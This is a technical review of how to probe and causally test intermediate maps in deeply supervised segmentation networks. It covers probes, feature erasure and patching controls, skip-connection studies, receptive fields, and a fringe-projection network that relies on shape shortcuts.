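Haroon, Lakshman and colleagues (2026) probed a complete U-Net in *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry*. The network estimates the distance to an object at each pixel from one image of stripes projected onto the scene. They trained it on 240 simulated images of 40 objects, froze it, and then trained probes at nine layers to predict either the distances or the object's edges. The table gives each probe's mean squared error in thousandths.

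| Layer | Distance | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 2.28 | 0.39 |
| Encoder 2 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| Encoder 3 | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| Encoder 4 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Bottleneck | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Decoder 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Decoder 2 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Decoder 3 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Decoder 4 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Distance is easiest to read in the decoder after its first block. The first decoder block does no better than the last encoder block, and the error halves only at the second decoder block. If a segmentation U-Net behaved the same way, an auxiliary loss on the first decoder block would push that block to produce something that ordinary training tends to produce one block later.

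Resolution may explain part of this pattern, since edges are also hardest to read at the bottleneck and the first decoder block, where the grid is coarse. The rise at the last decoder block is odd, because the network computes its output from those features. It suggests that differences of this size partly reflect how well each probe trained. Haroon and colleagues call their method linear probing, but each probe has four convolutional layers, so it can combine neighbouring positions, which a 1×1 head can't do. They mainly studied whether the network relies on object outlines instead of the stripes, rather than the role of depth.

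Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, measured segmentation itself in language models that accept images. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of patches, an adapter converts each patch into the format the language model uses, and the language model processes the patches along with text. Wu, Kim and Akata froze these systems, without training them to produce segmentation maps, and trained a separate linear probe at each stage to classify every patch, on a dataset of scenes with 150 classes. The table gives mean IoU in per cent for three vision encoders with the same language model.

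| Vision encoder | Encoder output | After the adapter | Best language-model layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| SigLIP | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 |

A linear probe read the segmentation less accurately at the adapter, then more accurately again in the language model. The language model receives the image only through the adapter, so the information it recovered must still have been in the adapter's output, spread over the patches or in a form the probe couldn't use. A low probe score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a network hasn't yet located an object. With SigLIP, the score peaked at layer 12 and then declined, so later layers don't always give better maps.

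These systems are very different from a U-Net, with no decoder that enlarges the features and no skip connections from the encoder. But CLIP and DINOv2 keep a grid of 24×24 patches throughout, which rules out changes in resolution as the cause of the drop. In a U-Net, resolution and depth change together.

### A segmentation that a simple probe cannot read

Without an auxiliary loss, a block can hold the segmentation in any form that later blocks can use. A low probe score in a plain network could therefore mean that the segmentation is absent, or that it is present in a form the probe can't decode. In the second case, an auxiliary loss might make the segmentation easier to decode without changing where it is located.

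Saurez and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They trained a two-layer network to do division in modular arithmetic, with a non-linear output head instead of the usual linear one. The head was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same features was right only about 20% of the time. When they used other random starting weights, some of the networks arranged their features in a regular circular pattern, and the linear probe also succeeded in those runs and no others. This is a toy task, but the result shows that a linear probe can miss most of what a non-linear layer can use.

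A larger probe is the obvious remedy, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. Results from Kubaty and colleagues give some idea of how much head size matters. On a frozen plain classifier with a quarter of the computation allowed, one-layer heads reached 26.4% accuracy and the best two-layer heads reached 34.0%. One-layer heads trained together with the network reached 42.5%, so the larger heads closed a little under half of the gap between frozen and joint training. Some of the benefit of early losses may therefore come from making existing information easier to read, but the rest probably comes from earlier layers computing more.

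### Does early supervision strain the features?

Several teams argue that ordinary deep supervision pushes early layers too hard toward the final task. In *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives*, Li and Chen (2020) start from the usual view that an image classifier's shallow layers hold fine spatial detail and its deep layers hold information about classes. A classifier attached to a shallow layer pushes that layer to separate the classes immediately, which they call "too aggressive" because the layer may lose detail that later layers need. They add that gradients from losses at different depths can conflict in the shared early layers and partly cancel.

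As a remedy, Li and Chen give each side branch several layers of the same kind as the main network, and they train the branches and the main output to make matching predictions. To support their argument, they cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which auxiliary classifiers lowered the final accuracy, and lowered it more the earlier they were attached.

In *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2019) measured how the complexity of auxiliary classifiers affects a network's final accuracy. They attached the classifiers at two depths of ResNet-18 and trained it on ImageNet. Simple classifiers lowered the final accuracy by 1.17 percentage points, while more complex ones raised it by 0.60. Complex classifiers do more of the computation themselves, so the main network doesn't have to change as much.

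This complicates reading early maps, because a 1×1 head gives the map most closely tied to the block's features but is also the kind of head most likely to alter them. The argument applies less strongly to decoders than to classifiers, because an early decoder block comes after the encoder has extracted high-level features, and fine detail can still reach the output through the skip connections.

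Borse, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *HS3*, kept the early losses but gave the early layers easier tasks. They first trained a segmentation network with ordinary deep supervision and recorded which classes each supervised layer confused. For each early layer, they then merged the most confused classes, such as "person" and "rider", until the ratio of mean IoU to the number of classes matched that of the final output. If the final output scores 40% on 40 classes, an early layer that would score 20% on 20 merged classes is assigned those 20. They then trained a new network with the merged classes at its early layers and the full set at its output. The table gives the final output's mean IoU in per cent.

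| Network | Images | No early losses | All classes at every depth | Fewer classes at early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNetv2-w18-OCR | indoor scenes | 40.6 | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| HRNetv2-w48 | indoor scenes | 47.2 | 47.0 | 47.6 |
| HRNetv2-w18 | street scenes | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.1 |

Easier tasks helped in all three comparisons, which fits the view that the full task strains early layers. But the gains over ordinary deep supervision are only 0.4 to 0.6 points, and Borse and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. When they made the tasks even easier, with only 5 classes at the first supervised layer and 16 at the second, the HRNetv2-w18-OCR score fell from 41.7 to 41.5, so the exact number of classes seems to matter little.

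The merged classes also change what an intermediate map means. A map shows "person or rider" as one region because the training target combined the two classes. The features at that layer may already distinguish them, so the single region doesn't establish that the network separates them only later. The progression from broad to specific classes comes at least partly from the choice of targets.

In *μ−Net*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues argue that deep supervision in medical segmentation hinders learning when there is a mismatch between each intermediate prediction and the mask used to train it. The two result from very different processing steps, so they contain "semantics with different depth". Their network adds a second decoder that generates training targets for the intermediate layers, and it outperformed earlier deeply supervised networks on four public datasets. That supports the design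 as a whole, but better accuracy alone doesn't establish that the mismatch held the earlier networks back.

Contrastive deep supervision removes class labels from the intermediate losses. It trains the intermediate layers to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. The method aims to keep the short gradient path without forcing class information into shallow layers. However, the intermediate outputs are no longer maps that a person could read.

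In 2014, Lee and colleagues instead expected no conflict between early and final losses, since later layers can in principle preserve a good early solution. Some later results for the final output fit this view. In *Multi-Exit Semantic Segmentation Networks*, applying the early losses in turn raised the final mean IoU from 59.0% to 59.9%. But applying them all at once lowered it to 58.3%, so interference seems to depend on how training combines the losses.

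Deep supervision can greatly change how much of the answer is readable early in the network while barely affecting final accuracy, so good final accuracy is poor evidence that early losses left the features unchanged. In Kubaty and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, training the heads and the network together changed accuracy by less than a point at full computation but by more than 14 points at a quarter of the computation.

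## Does the final segmentation depend on what the early map shows?

In most deeply supervised networks, no later layer receives the early map, so the final segmentation can't depend on it directly. The segmentation can still depend on the features the auxiliary head uses to compute the map, though this is much harder to check. Researchers have edited the internal features of several segmentation networks to find out what the output depends on, but nobody seems to have published such a test on a deeply supervised decoder.

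### Maps that later blocks never receive

The defect-finding network in *DeltaSeg* (2026) and the microscopy network in *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025) each have three auxiliary heads that run only during training.

Deleting such heads from a finished network doesn't affect the rest of its computation, so the final segmentation stays the same. Training without the heads can change the segmentation, and in the microscopy study, leaving deep supervision out of the full model lowered Dice by 1.24%. The auxiliary losses therefore led to better weights, but this result doesn't show whether the finished network uses what the early maps show.

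### Networks that feed an early map forward

Other designs do use early maps when they segment an image. A merged output adds the early scores to the final ones, so the final segmentation depends on them by design. *Rethinking Deep Supervision for Brain Tumor Segmentation* describes the deep supervision guided transformer, a network that extracts features from its segmentation head and uses them to refine the decoder's features and remove noise.

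Cheng, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation*, describe a network called Mask2Former, in which each early mask controls the image features available to the next layer. The network represents each possible segment by a list of numbers, known as a query. Every decoder layer updates the query with a weighted average of image features, and the network then predicts a mask from the updated query. The next layer gives zero weight to positions outside this mask:

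$$X_l = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\mathcal{M}_{l-1} + Q_l K_l^{\top}\right)V_l + X_{l-1}$$

Here $X_l$ contains the queries after layer $l$, $Q_l K_l^{\top}$ measures how well each query matches each position, and $V_l$ contains the image features to average. The mask term $\mathcal{M}_{l-1}$ is 0 where the previous mask's probability is above 0.5 and $-\infty$ elsewhere.

Suppose that three positions match a query with scores of 2, 2 and 0, and that the early mask clearly includes the first and third. If the mask gives the second position a probability of 0.51, the three weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. If it gives 0.49, the weights are 0.88, 0 and 0.12. A tiny change in the early mask can remove a position from the next layer's input. The last term in the formula also carries the old query forward unchanged, so the mask isn't the only link between layers.

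Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues tested this dependence in *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025). Their network, EoMT, applies the same kind of masking in the last four blocks of a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They scored it on everyday photographs by panoptic quality, which combines how many segments a network finds with how well it outlines them.

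| Masks during training | Masks during use | Panoptic quality |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 56.2 |
| yes | no | 27.4 |
| gradually phased out | no | 56.0 |
| never | no | 53.2 |

The network trained with masks depends on them, since switching them off halves its score. But the last two rows show that a network trained without masks can segment almost as well. The information in the masks therefore adds at most 3 points, and most of the 29-point drop must come from running the network in a condition it was not trained for. Masking may not account for all 3 points either, because the network that never used masks was also trained without losses on intermediate masks.

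### A perfect early map that the output ignores

In the side-branch design, the question is whether the later blocks use the same features as the auxiliary head. They don't have to.

Suppose an early decoder block has two channels, $a$ and $b$, both equal to +1 inside a tumour and −1 everywhere else. The auxiliary head gives each position a tumour score of $5a$, so the early map is perfect. The later blocks could compute the final score in many ways. The table shows the final tumour probability at a position inside the tumour for three of them.

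| Final score | No edit | $a$ erased (set to 0) | $a$ taken from normal tissue (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5b$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $3a + 2b$ | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| $5a$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

All three networks produce the same early map and the same final map for every image, so nobody could tell them apart from the maps. In the first network, the final output does not depend on anything the early map shows. Training allows this because channel $a$ satisfies the auxiliary loss and channel $b$ satisfies the final loss.

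The second network uses $a$, but an experimenter could easily miss this. Erasing $a$ lowers the tumour probability to 0.88, which still gives the right label, so the Dice score of the final map wouldn't change. Replacing $a$ with its value from normal tissue flips the label. Experimenters should therefore try both kinds of edit and measure changes in the class scores as well as in the finished mask.

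*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general version of this point for a simplified network. The effect of inserting a signal and the effect of removing the component that carries it depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other without further assumptions. The paper also reports a trained network in which inserting a signal at one site was more than enough to change the answer, but removing that site left most answers correct.

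### Removing a block or removing a direction

The crudest way to test dependence is to set all of a block's features to zero. In a U-Net, everything from the bottleneck reaches the output through the first decoder block, so zeroing that block removes the coarsest features and the wide view of the image they contain. The segmentation will probably get much worse whether or not the later blocks use the part of the features that the head uses.

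For a two-class head on 256 channels, that part is the single direction $d$ described earlier. To test whether the final segmentation depends on the map, an experimenter has to change the features along $d$ and leave the other 255 directions unchanged.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) does this with a Vision Transformer, for a probe that estimates distance from the camera. The same formula works for a segmentation head. If $\hat{d}$ is the head's direction scaled to length 1, the edited features are

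$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

In the earlier example, a position has features (1, 2) and the head's score is the first channel minus the second, which gives −1. The formula changes the features to (1.5, 1.5), which makes the score 0 and leaves the sum of the channels at 3. Applying the formula at every position gives them all the same score, so the early map becomes a uniform grey. The later blocks then run as usual on the edited features.

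If the final output doesn't change after this edit, the later blocks may never have used the segmentation at this depth, or they may have used a second copy of it in another direction. To check for a second copy, the experimenter can train a new head on the edited features. If the new head also produces a good map, the block still contains the segmentation, and the experimenter can erase that head's direction too and repeat the test.

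### Four tests

The next table lists four tests of whether the final output uses the head's direction, with the result that each answer predicts.

| Test | The output uses the direction | The output does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the direction | the tumour fades or disappears from the final map | the final map changes no more than after a random edit of the same size |
| Insert values from another image | the tumour moves towards its place in the other image | the tumour stays where it was |
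| Cut a skip connection into a later block | the outline gets worse but the tumour stays in place | the tumour may disappear even though the early map still shows it |
| Study images where the early map is wrong | the final map often repeats the mistake | the final map often corrects it |

Inserting features from another run of the network is a form of activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines as substituting part of the activity at an intermediate layer. *From Edges to Depth* uses a narrow version on 20 pairs of images that differ greatly in distance, replacing only the component that the distance probe uses and leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged. For a decoder, an experimenter could take the component along the head's direction from an image with a tumour on the right and insert it into the run for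 an image with a tumour on the left. If the final map then shows a tumour on the right, the later blocks must be using that direction to place it.

Cutting a skip connection tests this less directly. In the basal cell carcinoma network, the skip connections into the second, third and fourth decoder blocks join after the first map, so cutting them can't change that map. If cutting them removes the tumour from the final output, the later blocks depend on encoder information that the early map doesn't provide, but they may also depend on the early block's tumour signal.

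Cases where the two maps disagree take no extra work to collect, but they are the weakest evidence. Both maps come from the same encoder, so they will often share mistakes even if the later blocks don't use the head's direction. There may also be few such cases. In the carcinoma study, the first block got 76 sections wrong and the final output got 71 wrong. The paper doesn't report how many sections both got wrong, so the two could disagree on as few as five.

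Such cases are more useful when an experimenter intervenes. Suppose the early map misses a tumour that the final map shows. The experimenter could shift the block's features along the head's direction until the early map marks the tumour, then check whether the final output becomes more confident. If both maps miss the tumour, the same edit would show whether correcting the early map also corrects the final one.

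### Controls

Any sufficiently large change to a network's features will damage its output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image network, therefore examines how much of an edit's effect would result from any disturbance of the same size at the same place.

*From Edges to Depth* sensibly repeats its erasure with ten random directions, but it doesn't match the size of the original edit. Suppose the feature vector at a position has norm 16 and its component along the head's direction is 8. In 256 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 16/√256, or 1. Erasing the head's direction then moves the features eight times as far as erasing a random one, so it could do more damage even if the head's direction had no special role. A fairer control would also move the features by 8 along the random direction.

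An untrained network is a useful control, as it is for probes. If a head trained on an encoder with random weights produces a map almost as good as the deeply supervised one, a good early map is weak evidence of what the final segmentation depends on.

Edits can also create features that the network never produces from real images. In the toy network, $a$ and $b$ agree in every real image. An edit that changes only $a$ makes them disagree, and training has never shaped how the later blocks handle that combination. The EoMT result shows how large such an effect can be, since most of the damage from switching off the masks disappeared in networks trained to work without them. Replacing a component with its average over many images, instead of zero, keeps the features closer to their usual range. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* lists the replacement value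 among the choices that affect the results of such experiments but that researchers often leave unstated.

The same paper cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing features along one direction can alter the output by activating a "dormant pathway", which the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. This is a particular problem for insertion tests.

For example, suppose a head adds two channels. The first is +1 in a tumour and −1 elsewhere, and the later blocks don't use it. The second is always 0 in real images, but the later blocks would respond strongly if it changed. They detect the tumour from a third channel, $b$, which is 1 at a tumour position, and the final score is $5b$ plus 8 times the second channel. The edit has to lower the head's sum there from 1 to −1 to match normal tissue, and it does so by lowering both of the head's channels by 1. The final score falls from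 5 to −3, and the tumour disappears from the segmentation. The experimenter would conclude that the output depends on the early map, although neither of the head's channels affects the output on real images.

A size-matched random edit wouldn't reveal this problem, because it would hardly touch the second channel. Checking whether the edited features resemble those from real images in every channel that changed would help. Erasing and inserting in small steps would also help, since a real dependence should usually show up before the features leave their normal range. *From Edges to Depth* varies its erasure strength in steps of a tenth.

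### What cutting skip connections has shown

The most common tests on U-Nets involve the skip connections. In *Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Wilm, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) removed them one at a time, starting with the one that carries the finest detail, and trained each version five times. They used synthetic images of malaria cells, two sets of microscope slides from dogs, and heart scans.

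Removing only the finest skip connection gave the best results on all four, with gains of up to 10% on images from the scanner used in training and 13% on images from other scanners. Removing all the skip connections usually made the network worse than the ordinary U-Net. The exception was skin tumours in dogs, where it made the network better. Without skip connections, everything the output uses has to pass through the bottleneck and the first decoder block, so for skin tumours the early part of the decoder can carry enough information for a good final segmentation.

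*Narrowing the semantic gaps in U-Net with learnable skip connections* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also found that the value of each skip connection depends on the images. A U-Net without skip connections was clearly worse than the full U-Net on skin lesions but nearly as good on colon glands and abdominal organs. On the abdominal organs, the best version kept only the deepest connection. In *UCTransNet* (2021), an earlier paper from the same project, the Dice score for cell nuclei ranged from 67.5% to 76.4% depending on which connection the network had.

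These results suggest that later blocks get the location of large structures mainly from the early decoder in some tasks and depend more on the skip connections in others. But they only show what a network can learn to work without. Wilm and colleagues trained every version separately, and Wang and colleagues probably did too, since they report cross-validation averages for each version. A trained U-Net could rely heavily on a connection that it would not have needed if it had been trained without it. In EoMT, the difference between removing masks before training and removing them afterwards was 26 points.

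### Edits to the features of trained networks

*Med-SegLens*, the brain-tumour study that separated encoder activity into individual features, also changed selected features at a middle encoder layer in trained networks, then ran the rest of each network as usual. In networks for three patient groups, it amplified the most active features by up to five times on the 60 worst-segmented cases from each group. Mean Dice rose from 25.3% to 43.0% for adults, from 58.8% to 62.0% for children, and from 59.2% to 63.8% for patients in sub-Saharan Africa.

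The edits to features for edema, the swelling around a tumour, are more informative because suppressing and amplifying them corrected opposite errors. A network trained on adults marked far too much edema in children. Suppressing its edema features raised the share of marked edema that was correct from 22.2% to 73.7%, and edema Dice from 39.4% to 74.2%. A network trained on children missed edema in adults, and amplifying the corresponding features raised the share it found from 35.3% to 48.5%. The final segmentation seems to depend on these features, because general damage to the network wouldn't explain such specific improvements.

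The study also changed random features as a control, with little effect. This control may be weaker than it seems because the method makes most features zero at any given position. If the study multiplied the random features by a constant, many would have stayed at zero. The study also tried offsets from −100 to 100 and used the correct segmentations to judge them. *Med-SegLens* describes this sweep as an analysis tool, and some offsets may have pushed the features far outside their normal range.

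The activity of a group of features was a poor guide to its importance. Tumour features made up 28.8% of the feature activity in SegFormer, the study's main network, and only 2.8% in its U-Net, but editing the relevant features improved segmentation in both networks. Similarly, the final output could depend on a region of an intermediate map more than the region's faintness suggests.

These experiments can't settle whether the final segmentation depends on early decoder maps. An edit in the middle of a U-Net's encoder reaches the output through both the bottleneck and skip connections, so the results don't show which route mattered. The networks also had no auxiliary heads whose maps could be compared with the output.

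*What You Show Is Not What You Get* (Hu and Sucholutsky, 2026) gives the clearest case of a segmentation network whose features contain a distinction that does not appear in its output. The network, SegGPT, receives an example image with part of it marked and has to mark the same thing in a new image. When only a face is marked in the example, SegGPT sometimes marks the whole person.

In each of 1,085 cases where the output spread from the requested part to the rest of the object, a linear probe trained on other images was used to separate the part from the rest, based on features from the last transformer block. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.926. This is the chance that it ranks a random position in the part above a random position in the rest, so 0.5 would be guessing. When the requested part was a person's face, for example, a map made from these features would show the face quite well,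 while the actual output showed the whole person.

The features also reflected which part the example marked. Hu and Sucholutsky kept both images the same and changed only which part the example marked. In the cases where the output spread too far, a single probe trained for all parts still gave a part a 0.30 higher probability of being the target, on average, when the example marked it than when it did not.

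They then edited the features of 200 cases just before the output layers. One edit strengthened the requested part by moving its features further from those of the rest of the object. Another moved the features of the rest of the object a quarter of the way towards the average background features.

| Edit | IoU for the requested part | Share of the part found | Share of the rest wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
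| None | 0.205 | 0.855 | 0.692 |
| Strengthen the part | 0.207 | 0.857 | 0.692 |
| Move the rest towards the background | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.036 |
| Move the rest in random directions by the same distance | 0.206 | 0.855 | 0.690 |
| Make edits of similar size at random locations | 0.194 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

The random edits show that the improvement depended on the edit's direction and location, not just its size.

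The output predictably depends on these features, because they come from the end of the network. Hu and Sucholutsky also used the correct masks to choose which positions to edit, so the higher IoU doesn't mean that the network could have corrected itself. The more important result is that making the rest look more like background changed the output a great deal, while increasing the difference between the part and the rest, which is close to what the probe detects, hardly changed it.

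This looks like the toy case, where the output layers use a different direction from the probe. But the comparison is confounded because the two edits changed different positions. The network had already marked most of the requested part, so strengthening that marking could improve little. Moving the rest of the object along the same part-versus-rest direction would have been a better test.

The distinction the probe reads may also be connected to the output. Hu and Sucholutsky gave the rest of the object its own colour in the example. The output then spread less, without losing accuracy on the part, in 46.9% of the cases where the probe worked well and 21.2% of the others. This is a correlation, and objects whose parts look very different might be easier both to probe and to segment.

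### The missing experiment

A deeply supervised decoder differs considerably from SegGPT and the networks in *Med-SegLens*. Its auxiliary loss trains the features to separate the classes along the head's direction, and its later blocks train on those features from the start, so they could easily learn to use that direction too. A decoder could still ignore channel $a$, as the toy network does, but nothing in training particularly favors that.

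The carcinoma network's final output therefore probably depends partly on what its first map shows, especially since the later blocks seem only to refine that map. The strength of this dependence is unknown because the tumour signal may also be present in the skip connections and in other directions of the block that produces the first map.

Le'Clerc Arrastia and colleagues could measure this dependence without training another segmentation network. On the validation slides with outlined tumours, they could erase the first head's direction, record how the final scores and Dice change, and repeat this with random edits of the same size. They could then swap that direction's values between patches with tumours in different places and check whether the tumours in the final maps move.

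## Do intermediate maps show why a region was marked?

Even if those edits showed that the carcinoma network's final output depends on its first map, a dermatopathologist looking at a wrongly marked region still wouldn't know what in the tissue caused the mistake, because the first map is only a coarser segmentation of the same tissue.

### A hair follicle marked as tumour

Le’Clerc Arrastia and colleagues show a test slide on which the network marked 10,656 µm² of a hair follicle as tumour, about twice the 5,120 µm² needed for a section to count as tumour. They report that hair follicles and other normal skin structures often cause false alarms.

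The heatmap shows where the network went wrong, but several explanations fit it. According to *Nodular and Micronodular Basal Cell Carcinoma Subtypes Are Different Tumors*, basal cell carcinoma typically forms nests of small, dark cells whose outer row lines up like a fence, often with a gap between the nest and the surrounding tissue. Hair follicles can have similar dark cells and a similar outer row. The network could have produced the same bright patch by responding to the dark cells, the outer row, the follicle's rounded outline, or something nearby.

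A complete lack of follicles in the training data is an unlikely cause. To balance the data, the team repeated patches containing look-alike structures, including follicles, which raised the number of these patches from 9,458 to 20,000. But the team used the dermatopathologists' outlines of these structures only to choose which patches to repeat. The training target gave follicles the same "normal" label as all other healthy tissue, so it did not identify what distinguishes a follicle from a tumour.

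The paper doesn't show the first decoder block's map for this follicle. The table lists what different maps would tell us.

| First map at the follicle | What it would show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly tumour | the features after one decoder block are already enough for the wrong label | whether colour, shape or surroundings produced those features |
| Uncertain, near 0.5 | later blocks made the wrong label more confident | what they added, and what caused the initial doubt |
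| Clearly normal | the wrong label appears only in later blocks | whether it came from fine detail in the skip connections or from a new use of the early features |

The first map probably marked the follicle too. The follicle covers about 42 cells of the 32×32 grid, so it is large enough to show up at that resolution. It was also well above the area limit, whereas the first block's five extra errors involved regions right at the limit. If the first map did mark the follicle, the mistake arose in the encoder or the first decoder block, but its cause is still unknown.

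### How much of the image one coarse cell depends on

A cell of the first map covers 16×16 pixels, and it is tempting to look for the evidence inside that square. But the features at each position depend on a much larger part of the image, called the receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its size from the width and stride of each layer. A layer's stride is how many positions it moves between one output and the next. Counting forwards from the image, the rule is

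$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

where $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $l$, $k_l$ is the width of the layer's filter, $s_l$ is its stride, and $j_l$ is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions. Both $r$ and $j$ start at 1.

The carcinoma network's encoder, ResNet34, begins with a filter 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2, so the field grows to 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 pixels and positions are 2 pixels apart. A pooling step of width 3 adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, bringing the field to 11. The remaining 32 convolutions on the main path all have width 3.

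| Part of ResNet34 | Distance between positions | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 2 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Pooling | 4 | 11 |
| Next 6 convolutions | 4 | 59 |
| Next 8 | 8 | 179 |
| Next 12 | 16 | 547 |
| Last 6 | 32 | 899 |

The input patch is only 512 pixels wide, so a position near its centre can depend on every pixel in the patch. A position in a corner can depend on pixels about 450 away in each direction. The first decoder block widens the receptive field slightly. In theory, the network could mark a cell as tumour because of tissue on the far side of the patch.

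In practice, distant pixels usually have much less influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by how much an output changes when that pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the area where this influence is not negligible. It is smaller than the theoretical receptive field because central pixels affect the output through more paths. For example, when a row of pixels passes through two filters of width 3, each output depends on five pixels. The middle pixel affects it through three paths, and the outermost pixels through one each.

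With more layers, the influence approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers of equally weighted filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers of width 3 have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is about four times as wide (161 pixels), but the standard deviation only doubles.

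Luo and colleagues also measured a street-scene segmentation network whose theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 after. If the same proportion held for the carcinoma encoder, its effective field would be about 270 pixels wide, or 17 cells of the first map. This is a rough guess, because the architectures and images differ. A field of that size would cover the whole follicle, which is about 100 pixels across, and about 80 pixels of tissue on each side.

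The effective field is also averaged over many images, so a pixel with little influence on average could still be decisive in a particular image. It narrows down where the evidence is likely to be but doesn't identify what the evidence was.

The carcinoma team could test whether the surroundings matter with little extra work. They cut each section into patches that overlap by at least half, so most tissue appears in several patches with different surroundings. If the follicle's tumour probability changed a lot from patch to patch, the surroundings would probably be influencing it. The follicle's position relative to the patch border also changes, so the team would need to check that the probability for ordinary tissue doesn't vary as much.

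### A plausible map from the wrong evidence

Haroon and colleagues trained a U-Net to estimate distance from projected stripes, and their results show how an output can look reasonable without being based on the intended evidence. In the standard method, a projector casts stripes onto an object, and the stripes' position in the camera image depends on how far away the surface is. Engineers photograph a series of shifted stripe patterns, 18 in this study, and calculate where each pixel lies within its stripe. They use further patterns to work out which stripe the pixel is in, then triangulate the distance to within a millimetre.

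The network received only one photograph. The brightness at a pixel is

$$I = A + B\cos\Phi$$

where $A$ is the background brightness, $B$ is the strength of the pattern, and $\Phi$ is the phase, which increases by $2\pi$ from each stripe to the next. Adding $2\pi$ to the phase doesn't change the brightness, so neighbouring stripes look the same. Haroon and colleagues prove that the brightness therefore can't determine the distance unless something else identifies the stripe. The error from choosing the wrong stripe grows with the square of the distance, which makes it about four times as large at 2 metres as at 1 metre.

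Haroon and colleagues' best network had a mean error of 14.5 mm, or 18% of the objects' depth range, on objects it had not seen in training. Its outputs had roughly the right shapes, but the researchers suspected that it was recognising objects from their outlines and filling in typical shapes without decoding the stripes.

Haroon and colleagues compared heatmaps of the network's relevant regions with maps of object edges and of stripe contrast. The average correlation was 0.136 with edges and 0.107 with stripe contrast. Both correlations are weak, as the researchers acknowledge, and the difference between them is small. Their probes also predicted edges with less error than distance, but an edge map is mostly zero, so a probe can get a low error without finding many edges.

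A more direct test used a flat plane 1.8 metres from the camera, within the range used in training. A network that decoded the stripes should have given the whole plane the same depth. Instead, most of the output was near zero, with a mean of 0.088. Values ranged from −1.19 to 4.38, although all the training values lay between 0 and 1. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the network treated the plane as background because there was no familiar shape to fill in.

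The extreme values are clearly wrong, but the values near zero are harder to interpret. Training rescaled each object's distances to run from 0 at its nearest point to 1 at its farthest, and also set the background to 0. A flat plane facing the camera has no range of distances to rescale, so 0 could mean "background" or "nearest surface".

Another result suggests that the network uses more than outlines. When Haroon and colleagues blacked out the background stripes and retrained the network, the error on objects rose from 16.2 to 45.0 mm. An object's outline is at least as visible to a person against a black background, so a network that used only outlines should still have worked. The researchers suggest that background stripes give the network a reference for the stripes on the object, and that natural breaks in the pattern mark edges better than artificial ones.

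The network therefore probably relies heavily on shape and uses the stripes in some way, but not well enough to measure a plane. An intermediate depth map of an ordinary object wouldn't have revealed this, because both strategies produce roughly the right shape. Haroon and colleagues found the problem by changing the input so that the two strategies should give different answers.

### Do networks and pathologists use the same tissue?

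Evidence from basal cell carcinoma also suggests that an accurate network can rely on different tissue from a pathologist. In *Artificial neural networks and pathologists recognize basal cell carcinomas*, Kimeswenger, Tschandl and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 820 slides to decide whether a slide contains the tumour. It detected 96.5% of the tumour slides and correctly classified 91.0% of the others as tumour-free. The regions that influenced the network's decisions differed significantly from those where pathologists looked, as recorded by eye tracking (p < 10⁻⁴).

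An earlier version of the work, Kimeswenger, Rumetshofer and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting cutaneous basal cell carcinomas*, explains how the network produces its map of important regions. It divides a slide into patches of 224×224 pixels, turns each into a list of features $h_k$, and gives each an attention weight $a_k$. The weights add up to 1. The network then classifies the weighted average of the features, so its score for the slide is

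$$\sum_k a_k\,(v \cdot h_k)$$

where $v$ contains the weights of the final layer. The map displays the attention weights $a_k$, but a patch's contribution also depends on $v \cdot h_k$. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.2 contributes 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a score of 3 contributes 0.3. The brightest patch on the map is therefore not always the one that contributes most.

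Eye tracking has a similar limitation, since a pathologist may look at a place to rule something out. The comparison shows that the network and the pathologists focused on different places, but not which tissue features either used. Unlike a segmentation network, this one learned only from whole-slide labels, so it could use any tissue that tends to accompany a tumour.

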